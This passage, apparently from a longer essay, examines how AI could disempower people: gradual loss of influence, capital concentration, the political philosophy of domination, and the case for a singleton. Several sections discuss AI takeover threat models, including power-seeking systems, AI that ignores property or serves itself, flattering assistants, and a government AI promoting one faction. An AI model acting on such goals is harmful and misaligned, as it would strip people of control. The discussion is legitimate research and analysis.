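#### Why one system might not rescue another

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only move the problem, because citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. If the state also protected people from harmful AI-made culture, it would gain power over what they read and believe.

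Influence can spread harm from one system to another as well as contain it. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies with much larger profits would have the same opportunity, and a strong interest in fewer restrictions on replacing workers.

The argument shows how losing influence could lead to further losses, but it does not estimate how strong the pressures are. It also depends on AI continuing to improve until people are dispensable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technical progress will continue uninterrupted. A war or a shortage of computer chips could leave employers and governments dependent on people for much longer.

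### Would the owners lose control too?

Many readers of the paper asked why the people who own the machines would lose control. The fullest statement of this objection is an Alignment Forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. Its author argues that when wages disappear, all income goes to capital, which people own and can have superhuman AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between systems that are cheap to copy might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. People would also have nearly all the money, so they would decide what kinds of culture found a paying audience.

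The same reasoning applies to politics. A few dozen people lead the most important governments and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they could find out that they were about to lose power and agree to prevent it. Most people might then lose their influence while a small group kept theirs, leaving control concentrated. The author guesses that scenarios in which everybody loses power, even though AI systems do what their users intend, are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

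*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what happens when some people control AI systems that no longer need human help. In this model, the controllers no longer gain anything from trading with everyone else, and unless laws still bind them, other people's prospects depend on how much the controllers care about them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that people who controlled an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity could take over however they preferred, for instance covertly or by manipulating others into accepting them as leaders.

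Two of the paper's authors replied to the objection in the comments of the LessWrong thread *gradual disempowerment*. One conceded that the paper had not directly addressed it, and agreed that AI systems loyal to their users might help those users avoid ruinous competition, but worried that cooperation would still take a lot of resources. The author gave the example of a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so its instructions conflict. Rival factions keep rewriting them, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one particular power structure while everyone else is marginalized.

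The other author questioned how much control leaders have even now. A chief executive or prime minister gets status and money from an institution but spends much of the day doing what it requires. Companies and governments build most AI systems and will shape them to serve the institution, so these systems might not serve the person nominally in charge.

The critics in the thread answered this well by pointing out that shareholders today often don't know what their companies are doing but still receive the profits. Shareholders don't have to coordinate with anyone to want to keep their money, and they would presumably vote against an arrangement that took it away. One critic asked for a concrete story, plausible at each step, in which power passes to AI systems with values that no human shares.

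*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to construct a plausible story of how people could gradually lose their influence. In it, around twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies gradually stop selling truthful ones. It becomes fashionable to think that AI systems should pursue their own projects. Owners who want to keep up must use systems that return a little value to them and spend over 99% of the resources on other things. A minority with honest advisers sees what is happening but owns too little to change the outcome. The post calls the story coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely, partly because it requires so many people to ignore their own interests for so long.

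The post also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond. This is true early on, when people could still vote, strike and refuse to buy. Later they might understand the problem much better but have less power to act on it.

On balance, the objection seriously weakens the claim that every human being would lose influence, but not the claim that most people would. Someone with no capital and no valuable labour has zero decisiveness whether a few owners end up in charge or nobody does. Their success could differ a lot between the two cases, because the owners would at least have human values.

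### When AI gains power, do people lose it?

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that the kind of power at stake determines whether influence lost by one party must pass to another. Discussions of disempowerment often assume that it must. "Power to" is the ability to do things, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who becomes rich by curing cancer can do more, and so can the patients. "Power over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, so a person can have it only if someone else is subject to it.

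The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns "power to", meaning the ability to achieve goals. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. It doesn't follow that people will have less power unless something else happens, such as the AI taking resources that people rely on or using its abilities to control them.

Bales then distinguishes three ways people could lose out. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good daily life, with food, friends and meaningful activities. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. In one of his examples, people keep Earth and flourish there while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way as they like. Nobody on Earth is incapacitated, but humanity is disenfranchised because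 it has no say in nearly all of what happens in the galaxy.

AI systems may have a reason to control people only if their abilities fall within a certain range. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one would neither need human workers nor be threatened by human resistance. A very strong system could still harm people by taking their resources, but probably only if its goals were so ambitious that more resources would always help achieve them. Bales considers the evidence for such goals speculative and concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment remain uncertain.

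He is mainly concerned with AI systems that seize power, but the distinction also applies to gradual change. A financial system could become too complicated for anyone to control, even if no AI had power over anybody. But people could also hand a great deal of work to AI and lose nothing they value. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers choose where to go but leave the flying to the pilot. The comparison holds only while people can still choose the goals that AI systems pursue.

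Bales's definition of disenfranchisement concerns humanity as a whole and counts even a dictator's whims as human influence. By this definition, humanity would be disenfranchised in World 4 but not in World 3, where one human decides everything. The definition therefore doesn't cover what the other inhabitants of World 3 have lost.

### Losing what one hardly had

If everyone alive today had an equal share of control over the future, each person's share would be about one eight-billionth, and most people probably have less. If a ruler or a machine took away their shares, each of them would lose almost nothing, so it is puzzling how these losses could add up to a disaster.

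Losing the vote reduces a person's chance of getting their way far more when everyone else loses it too. In Kirsch's model with a million voters, a person who loses the vote while everybody else keeps it sees that chance fall by one in two million. If nobody can vote and a ruler whose preferences are unrelated to theirs decides instead, each person's chance falls from 75% to 50%. This loss is half a million times larger, although each person has still lost only one vote.

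Derek Parfit described a similar mistake about small effects in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, but anyone who judged each press separately would conclude that nothing bad had happened.

A small chance of deciding an outcome can also be worth having when the outcome affects many people. If one option is worth $100 more than the other to each of a million people, choosing it creates $100 million in value, so a one-in-a-million chance of making that choice is worth $100 on average. The average stays the same in a larger population if the chance of casting the deciding vote falls in proportion, because more is at stake. Someone who cares about everybody therefore has more reason to vote than someone who cares only about their own $100,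 for whom the chance is worth almost nothing.

The result is less dramatic when people's preferences have nothing in common. In the coin-toss election, about 500,400 of the million voters get what they want on average, compared with about 500,000 under a ruler who decides at random. Abolishing the election would make little difference to how many people get what they want, because the votes contain hardly any information about what people generally want. Real opinions on some questions may be close to this. But almost everyone wants to avoid famine and torture, and a decision-maker with unrelated values could do enormous damage on such matters.

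People can lose their own say without their values losing influence. In Kirsch's model, a ruler picked at random from ordinary citizens, with the same leanings as everyone else, would agree with any given subject two-thirds of the time, compared with 75% for majority rule. A ruler who always followed opinion polls would match majority rule exactly. Most of the drop from 75% to 50% therefore comes from the ruler's values being unrelated to people's own.

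This matters especially for the long-run future, since everyone alive today may be dead when many of the decisions are made. A person who cares about those decisions may care mostly that somebody with similar values makes them. Majority rule offers much less protection to people with very unusual values, who rarely win a vote.

Considering only two options also overstates how often a decision-maker would satisfy a person whose preferences are unrelated to its own. If there were a thousand possible uses for a galaxy and the person wanted one of them, a random choice would satisfy them 0.1% of the time, compared with 50% if there were only two.

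### A say apart from results

Suppose the ruler of World 3 follows the polls, so that the laws are the ones people would have voted for and each subject's success is the same as in a democracy. Many philosophers think that something is still wrong, even though nobody has lost anything in terms of results.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) describes a slave whose kindly master never gives an order the slave dislikes and may never interfere at all. The master could still interfere tomorrow, and the slave could not stop it. Pettit says that the slave suffers domination because everything depends on the master's goodwill. A sensible slave would therefore flatter the master and watch for changes of mood. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, this slave would be free, which Pettit considers absurd.

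According to Pettit, power doesn't dominate people if they control how it is used. His later book *On the People's Terms* (2012) defends democracy for this reason, arguing that citizens who share equally in controlling the state can accept its power without depending on anyone's mercy. A ruler who follows opinion polls would not satisfy him, because the ruler could choose to stop following them.

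Thomas Simpson's "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) raises a difficulty for Pettit's view. Enough of your neighbours, acting together, could overpower both you and the police. If the mere possibility of interference is domination, then everyone is dominated everywhere. A defender of Pettit can reply that a master can decide to interfere, whereas an unorganised crowd can't decide to do anything. Whether or not that reply works for crowds, it doesn't clear the ruler of World 3 of domination, because the ruler is one person and can decide at any moment.

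Niko Kolodny traces the problem to social hierarchy. In "Rule Over None II" (2014), he argues that people have a claim against standing below others who have more power and authority, an idea close to Elizabeth Anderson's ideal of equal standing. Democracy answers this claim by giving everybody an equal opportunity to influence decisions. The view explains why people might care about having one vote in a hundred million. That vote will almost certainly never decide the result, but it ensures that nobody else is entitled to more influence.

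In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), Richard Arneson rejects the idea that people are owed a say for its own sake. He argues that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, who must obey the result whether they like it or not, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. In his view, people should have political power only if giving it to them leads to the best results overall, including the protection of everyone's rights. He thinks democracy usually passes this test, but he would choose another system if it reliably did better.

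Kolodny worries about hierarchy, but Arneson can answer that unequal power doesn't have to be an insult. Patients don't feel degraded when a surgeon decides where to cut. But they agreed to the operation, could have gone to another hospital, and can sue if it goes wrong. World 3's subjects can do none of these things, so the surgeon is a poor model for their ruler.

The two sides would disagree most clearly about two worlds with identical laws, incomes and lifespans, one where people vote for the laws and one where a ruler issues them. Arneson would have no reason to prefer either, unless living under a ruler made people unhappy, which would count as a result. Pettit and Kolodny would prefer the one with elections. The choice would be harder if the ruler's world also cured a painful disease that the voters' world could not, and the ideas of domination and hierarchy include no measure of how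 much better health would justify accepting either. It seems reasonable to value having a say for its own sake, but not so much that no improvement in people's lives could outweigh it.

#### World 3

Pettit would regard the ruler as a kindly master on a global scale, and Kolodny would object that one person stands above everyone else. Arneson would compare World 3 with the alternatives. He would accept it if it protected people's rights and kept them healthier and happier than any democracy could, provided the ruler stayed benevolent.

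His test is harder to pass than it may seem. One ruler's mistakes affect the whole world, and subjects who can't remove the ruler may be afraid to report the mistakes. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to want other people to have a say.

#### World 4

These objections have much less force in World 4. Nobody there stands above anyone else, so Kolodny's complaint about hierarchy does not apply. People also still have equal influence, since nobody has any. Whether Pettit's complaint applies depends on what the systems are like. If they have goals of their own and could turn on people whenever they chose, they are in a master's position. Bales cites Robert Sparrow's argument that we should want to avoid this even if the AI is friendly. If the systems are a complicated set of automated procedures with no will of their own, living under them is more like living in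 a difficult climate, which limits people without dominating them.

The case against World 4 therefore rests mainly on results. A human ruler usually shares some of the subjects' values, can listen to a complaint and might hand back power. Unsteered systems may only loosely reflect what people wanted when they set them up. If the systems run well, Arneson would have no objection, and people might live happily for a long time.

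Kulveit and colleagues think that people would lose a great deal even then, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards goals it had chosen. People have sometimes noticed that things were going badly and changed course together, even if humanity has never done much directing overall. No one planned the spread of farming or the Industrial Revolution, and most people had no say in either, but in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The inhabitants of World 4 might discover similar damage and all agree that it had to stop, but have no way of stopping it.

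## Whether unequal wealth turns into concentrated control

World 2 left open whether a thousand people who owned nearly everything would also decide everything. Many people who worry about AI and inequality assume they would, and treat concentrated control as a later stage of the same problem. If that is right, preventing extreme wealth would also prevent rule by a few.

Most of the argument comes from two works. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025; Laine also writes as L Rudolf L) argues that states and companies will stop investing in ordinary people once AI does the work. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains how the largest fortunes could keep growing faster than all the others. Together they suggest a chain of five steps.

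1. AI and robots replace human labour.
2. Income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of capital, such as factories, data centres and robots.
3. The richest owners save more and earn higher returns, so the gap between them and everyone else keeps growing.
4. They use their wealth to buy political power.
5. Machines now do both the work and the fighting, so the powerful no longer need anyone's cooperation and nobody can take the power back.

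Any step could fail even if all the earlier ones happened. If each step had an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 33% chance.

### From wages to capital income

The first two steps are separate, because machines can take over a great deal of human work without reducing workers' share of income. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) argued that wealth tends to concentrate until wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because production needed both capital and labour. For example, a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. When the rich accumulated more machines, each machine brought in less income, and workers earned more because they had better equipment.

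They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs a new well gets richer. But if every owner keeps digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than they did at the start.

Whether this correction works depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily firms swap machines for workers when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. In the standard model, where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $c$ is a constant,

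$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Suppose capital now receives 40% of all income, and the amount of capital per worker grows a hundredfold while technology otherwise stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Under 1% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 87% |
| Infinite (machines and people are interchangeable) | 98.5% |

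Historical evidence favours a value below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has moved between 20% and 40% without a lasting trend. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise treat the stable labour share as a long-standing pattern that AI might break. But the argument that AI will break it rests on models and on what people expect AI to do, since no economy has yet had machines that could replace workers in general.

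Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. That could happen if machines and people became perfectly interchangeable in every task. Otherwise, capital would have to keep accumulating forever. Its returns, after covering the cost of replacing old machines, would always have to exceed what savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year. Rapid progress raises the replacement cost, because next year's AI hardware makes this year's less valuable. Capital's share might therefore settle at 60% or 70%.

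This would leave workers with 30% or more of a much larger economy, and they could still strike. The objection is strong for the next stage of automation, when some tasks still need people, but weaker if AI eventually does everything. A shortage of land or energy might then stop capital from growing, but the income would go to the owners of the land and energy, not to workers. Even if robots were perfect substitutes for workers, people could earn whatever it cost to hire a robot for the same job, though that might not be enough to live on.

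### How far the gaps could widen

If wages disappeared and everyone owned the same mixture of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel note that this alone would make the United States more unequal in income than any country on record. The highest income Gini so far is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at around 0.95, because people own different mixtures of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help build robots. About 42% of Americans own no shares.

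It would keep rising only if the wealth of the rich also grew faster. The rich have tended to save more of their income, and large investors can afford better managers and get into deals that small savers can't. Piketty's best-known evidence is that the endowments of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10% a year after inflation between 1980 and 2010, while American university endowments below $100 million earned about 6%. Private companies, which small savers can rarely buy into, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel.

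#### One per cent to half in fifty years

Suppose one holder starts with 1% of the world's wealth, and that their wealth grows by 15% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied each year by 1.15/1.05. The holder passes half when the ratio reaches one:

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.15/1.05)} \approx 50.5 \text{ years}$$

| Year | Holder's share of world wealth |
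|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 25 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 49% |
| 75 | 90% |

For the first 25 years the holder looks like an unusually successful investor. Starting with a tenth as much would delay the point at which the holder owns half of all wealth by only about 25 years. The difference in growth rates matters far more. If the lead were only four points, like the gap between the largest and smallest university endowments, the holder would need about 124 years to reach half. A ten-point lead also makes less difference in a very fast-growing economy. If everyone else's wealth doubled every year and the holder's grew by 110%, reaching half would take about 94 years.

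Several ordinary things would stop the process:

- **Spending.** A holder who each year spent a sum equal to 10% of their wealth at the start of the year would stay at 1%.
- **Taxes.** An annual tax of 8.7% on the holder's wealth would have the same effect.
- **Heirs.** Over 25 years the holder's wealth grows almost tenfold compared with everyone else's, so about ten heirs would have to divide it in each generation to prevent any of them from gaining ground. Four would not be enough.
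- **Imitation.** Other people could make the same investments. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might help small savers pool their money, though they doubt that the gap in returns would close completely.

Taxes might be the hardest to maintain, because owners can move their investments abroad. They can do this by building new factories there, without moving existing ones. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. At a 5% return, the other country has twice as much of the capital after about a decade, and at a 100% return, within a year.

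The example also assumes that the holder's lead in returns lasts. Once the holder owns most of the economy, their return is close to the economy's average, so they can stay ten points ahead only if something keeps everyone else's return low. This is easier to imagine if the holder already controls the law than if they only have good advisers.

Growing inequality between the rich and everyone else also does not necessarily produce a single dominant owner. Trammell and Patel predict that the world will end up belonging to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and restrict what their heirs can do with the wealth. This describes a class of people. If a thousand of them all earned the same high return, they could come to own practically everything, but their wealth relative to each other would never change, and the result would resemble World 2. To become the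 sole owner, someone would need a lasting advantage over the other rich people or would have to take their wealth by force.

### Why old fortunes faded

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noticed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) begins with a simple model in which whoever controls resources also controls what they produce, so patient investors who own 1% of the world now could own 1% of it indefinitely. Christiano gives four reasons why history hasn't worked like this and explains how machines could reverse each one.

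| Why a 1% share has not lasted | What machines could change |
|---|---|
| The next generation doesn't reliably share the owner's values | Owners could choose the values of new machines |
| Most income goes to workers, so 1% of capital earns only about 0.3% of world output | Owners of 1% of capital would also own about 1% of the machines that do the work |
| Governments tax and redistribute large incomes | Machines might gain votes and use them to protect the values they share with their owners |
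| Owners die, and their managers have slightly different aims | A machine could share the owner's aims exactly and manage the fortune forever |

The second reason can have a large effect by itself. Suppose everyone saves the same fraction of their income, the world's wealth grows by 3% a year, and our 1% holder has no wages. Because the holder receives only 0.3% of income, they provide 0.3% of new savings, and their share of wealth halves about every 33 years. The holder could keep their share constant by saving at 3.3 times the average rate, and some rich families save a lot. If capital received all the income, saving at the average rate would be enough to do so.

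The third reversal is the most speculative, since it requires governments to give machines political rights. The first and fourth require owners to be able to give machines the values they want. If they can't, a fortune managed by machines might serve the machines instead. Christiano also worried about this, and he called the prospect of influence becoming fixed plausible but very far from certain.

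Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, expect markets to keep eroding early advantages. They compare present fears with Marx's prediction that capital would accumulate until capitalism collapsed. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its industry today. Trade moves resources towards whoever can use them best, and an owner who refuses to sell gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911.

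The history is right, but it concerns companies more than personal fortunes. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, and after the break-up he owned about a quarter of each of the 34 companies that replaced it. Their share prices soon rose, so he became richer. Selling something at a fair price doesn't make the seller poorer either. Someone who sold a thousand galaxies to more productive owners would no longer control them but would have whatever the buyers paid.

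Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that owning a resource doesn't give anyone a monopoly on new ways to use it. Carnegie, for example, could not own the ideas of every future engineer. New fortunes have often come from outsiders with little money and a good idea, which is a main reason the list of the richest people keeps changing. Full automation threatens this turnover. Drago and Laine point out that exceptional talent is hard to buy today because such people are rare, hard to recognise and often attached to their own projects. An investor could copy an AI inventor as many times as the available computers allowed, and the next outsider with a good idea would have to compete against all of those copies.

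Antitrust also depends on the government being stronger than the company it wants to break up. Antitrust could certainly interrupt the chain early on, but after the fourth step it might be too late.

The political record of reducing inequality is also discouraging. Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017), on which Drago and Laine rely, concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from peaceful reform. Goldstein and Salib say that inequality is lower now than in Marx's time, but much of that fall happened during and around the two world wars.

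### What money buys in politics

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014) is the best-known study of whether wealth gives people more influence over policy. They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among Americans at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of about 40 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

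Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each predicted what the government did when considered separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the affluent and the interest groups still had substantial effects, but the effect of middle-income opinion fell almost to zero. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, compared with 45% of those that four in five supported.

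The data don't justify the strong conclusion, reported by many journalists, that the United States was an oligarchy. One reason is that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien showed in "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017) that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or about 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a difference small enough to be chance. Omar Bashir argued in "Testing Inferences about American Politics" (2015) that when two groups' opinions are so similar, the original model can greatly underestimate the average citizen's influence.

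Gilens reasonably answers that two groups with 49% and 51% support have majorities on opposite sides but barely disagree. It therefore makes sense to look at questions where the groups differ widely. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he had found that when support among the affluent and the middle differed by more than ten percentage points, policy followed the affluent and hardly responded to the middle.

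Both sides could be right, because they address different questions. In the terms used earlier for voters, Branham and his co-authors show that middle-income people have a lot of success, since they often get the policies they want. Gilens and Page study influence, and they acknowledge that ordinary citizens may get what they want only because richer people want it too. That agreement between richer and ordinary citizens might not last. Today an affluent lawyer and a bus driver both want a strong job market because they live mainly on wages, but people who owned the robots would have no such interest.

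The study also provides little evidence about the very rich, because a household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 and ordinary surveys include almost no billionaires. Elon Musk is a more extreme case. He spent about $290 million on the American elections of 2024, less than 0.1% of his fortune at the end of that year, and then got a prominent role in the new administration. The money bought him a great deal of access, but it didn't let him decide policy. When he campaigned a few months later against the president's main tax and spending bill, Congress passed it anyway.

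This evidence suggests that wealth gives people more influence over policy, but it doesn't show that a rich enough person could take over the government. All of it comes from a country where the rich still need workers and the government still needs taxpayers, so it might understate what the rich could do if they eventually needed nobody.

### Equal claims in Russia

Post-Soviet Russia shows how quickly equal claims can become unequal, and how much politics affects this. From October 1992 the government gave one privatization voucher to each of about 148 million citizens. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and its owner could exchange it for shares in a state company, put it in an investment fund or sell it. Inflation was destroying people's savings, few people knew what the companies were worth, and many sold their vouchers for cash. According to *Privatizing Russia* (1995),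 by Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, at the prices in the voucher auctions all of Russian industry was worth under $12 billion, which is about $80 per citizen.

Managers and workers ended up with most of the shares in a typical company, and managers often bought out the workers. The most famous fortunes came from a later scheme. In late 1995 the government, which was short of money and facing an election, borrowed from a few banks and offered shares in its most valuable companies as security. When it didn't repay, the banks ran auctions that they or their allies usually won. Buyers acquired 51% of the oil company Sibneft for about $100 million. Ten years later the state-controlled company Gazprom paid $13 billion for 73% of it, though the price of oil had roughly tripled. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky reported in "The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism" (2005) that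 by 2003, 22 business groups accounted for about 40% of sales in the industries covered by a World Bank survey.

It took about eleven years to go from one voucher each to 22 dominant groups. The case supports the expectation that equal claims to space resources, like those in "AI 2040", would end up in a few hands. A ban on selling the claims might not prevent this. In Czechoslovakia's first round of voucher privatization, people handed over about 70% of their voucher points to investment funds, whose managers could then control companies that other people nominally owned.

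Russia is a poor example of the next step, from wealth to control. The owners of the banks helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996 and had great influence for a few years. But in 2003 the police arrested Russia's richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had been funding opposition parties. The government then broke up his oil company, Yukos, and a state-owned company took most of it. Political connections had created the largest fortunes, and a stronger government was able to take one back. Control of Russia did become highly concentrated, but the man who gained it did so by commanding the state, not by spending the largest fortune.

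### When the powerful need nobody

The fifth step would end rulers' dependence on workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which has restrained them so far. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, Drago and Laine compare governments in this position to states that live on oil revenue, but they also discuss two countries that complicate the comparison.

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think rulers share resource wealth when they fear for their survival, and Oman's sultan had spent the early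 years of his reign fighting a Marxist rebellion.

A ruler who doesn't need people's work may therefore still treat them well, but fear of revolt seems to be an important reason for doing so. An obedient robot army would remove that fear too, which supports the fifth step. But one pair of countries is not much evidence, and rulers may also be generous because they want admiration or care about people.

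Established democracy is a better reason for doubt. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. If the same is true of AI, a lot depends on which countries automate first and how strong their institutions are at the time. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rising share from company taxes would show that a government depended less on workers, but not that it neglected them, because a government that taxed AI companies heavily to support its citizens would have the same figures.

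Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that as long as democracy lasts, automation should make redistribution easier, because nobody has to worry about discouraging hard work and most people think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. They also doubt that people need to be useful in production to have power, since people can also have power because they can destroy things, and new technology may make destruction easier for ordinary people.

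The first argument is good but assumes that democracy survives the fourth step. The second is much less convincing. The threat to release a virus is far more dangerous for everybody than the threat of a general strike was. A person who can release one threatens their neighbours as much as the rich, so nearly everyone would want the government to take the weapon away. The surveillance needed to do that would also make an organised revolt harder. Trammell and Patel hope that "with some imagination" a society could give people enough power to demand a say without enough to destroy the world, but they don't describe how.

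### Whether ownership would survive

The whole chain assumes that people with legal title to the machines will still control them. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that buying shares now is a poor way to own galaxies later. A superintelligent AI that doesn't do what humans want has no reason to respect share ownership, and one that acts in humanity's interests has no obvious reason to give most of the universe to people who happened to own the right shares.

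A possibility in between is that companies succeed in building AI that follows published rules, including a rule to obey the law, which protects property. Wealth might then survive because nobody with enough power decided to abolish it, much as it has survived many changes of government. This seems at least as plausible as an AI that redistributes everything on its own initiative, but it depends on whoever writes the rules. A small group able to change what the AI obeys could take other people's property without having been rich beforehand, or could leave property alone and overrule the owners only when it cared about the result.

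If ownership stopped mattering, wealth would no longer lead to control, but control could still become concentrated, for example through a coup. Inequality and concentrated control are therefore separate problems, though inequality can be an important cause of concentrated control. Wealth is probably easiest to turn into control in the years just before full automation, when money still buys computer chips, AI companies and politicians, and a fortune could put its owner in a position to command the systems that everyone else will later depend on.

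Preventing unequal wealth from turning into concentrated control could itself concentrate control. Trammell and Patel think a tax on capital would have to cover nearly the whole world, because untaxed countries would otherwise attract the investment and might outgrow all the others. If governments could not agree on such a tax, the only way to enforce it might be through an authority strong enough to overrule every owner and every state.

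## The case for one dominant actor with roughly good values

An authority strong enough to overrule every owner and every state would be a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. That decision-maker can defeat any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land. The ruler of World 3 would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few rules and otherwise left people alone. Even a moral code could be a singleton if everyone followed it and enforced it on others.

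Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and he expects this trend to continue. The trend is not entirely steady, because empires also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now.

### The argument for a single decision-maker

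Bostrom lists advantages and disadvantages of a singleton, and says that one could be good, bad or neutral. Some writers on AI go further and argue that a single dominant actor might be the safest outcome available.

1. Advanced AI will let its users invent new weapons and build still more powerful AI.
2. If many independent actors have such AI, they will race one another, and eventually one of them will cause a catastrophe.
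3. A single decision-maker has no rival to race against and can stop everyone else from developing the most dangerous technology.
4. It would also be so rich that treating everyone well would cost it almost nothing.
5. So even a modest amount of goodwill would be enough to give people good lives.
6. One dominant actor with roughly good values would therefore be better than many competing actors.

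The second and third steps concern coordination. Two rival states might both prefer to spend less on weapons, but neither can safely cut back first. Bostrom points out that arms races are costly even when they don't end in war. He also lists preventing extreme inequality as an advantage of a singleton, because one that formed early enough could stop a single state or elite from using a technological lead to take most of the world's resources.

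People who favour a monopoly on the most powerful AI doubt that anything less would control dangerous weapons. Defences would have to work against every weapon that a superintelligence could easily design. If defenders had a 95% chance of stopping each of ten unrelated kinds of weapon, they would stop all ten only about 60% of the time. Deterrence has worked between a few governments that want to survive, but thousands of small groups might include some that don't. Governments could also restrict ingredients, as they do with uranium. But if a small laboratory were enough to make a weapon, they would have to watch every laboratory, and restricting the AI might be easier.

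This is a good argument for giving somebody the power to enforce a ban, but it doesn't follow that the enforcer should be one person, or even one country. An international body could enforce the ban if no member could defy it, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include such a body. The argument for rule by one person or a small group therefore depends mostly on the claim that governments won't create an international enforcer in time.

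Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state adopts ruinous policies, rivals can overtake it, its citizens can leave, and reformers can point to a more successful neighbour. East Germans, for example, could see on West German television how people lived across the border. People in a bad singleton would have no neighbour to copy or escape to, which is much more serious if its rule is also irreversible. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might therefore preserve a variety of societies within it.

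### Would secure power improve a ruler?

The fourth and fifth steps depend on how a dominant actor would behave. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, defended an optimistic view in a 2026 exchange with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They revised their statements in response to each other for about ten rounds over a month and still disagreed. Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence yet, or that it followed human values in general. They debated what would happen if it simply obeyed its controllers, and whether very few or very many controllers would then be better.

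#### Fear and greed

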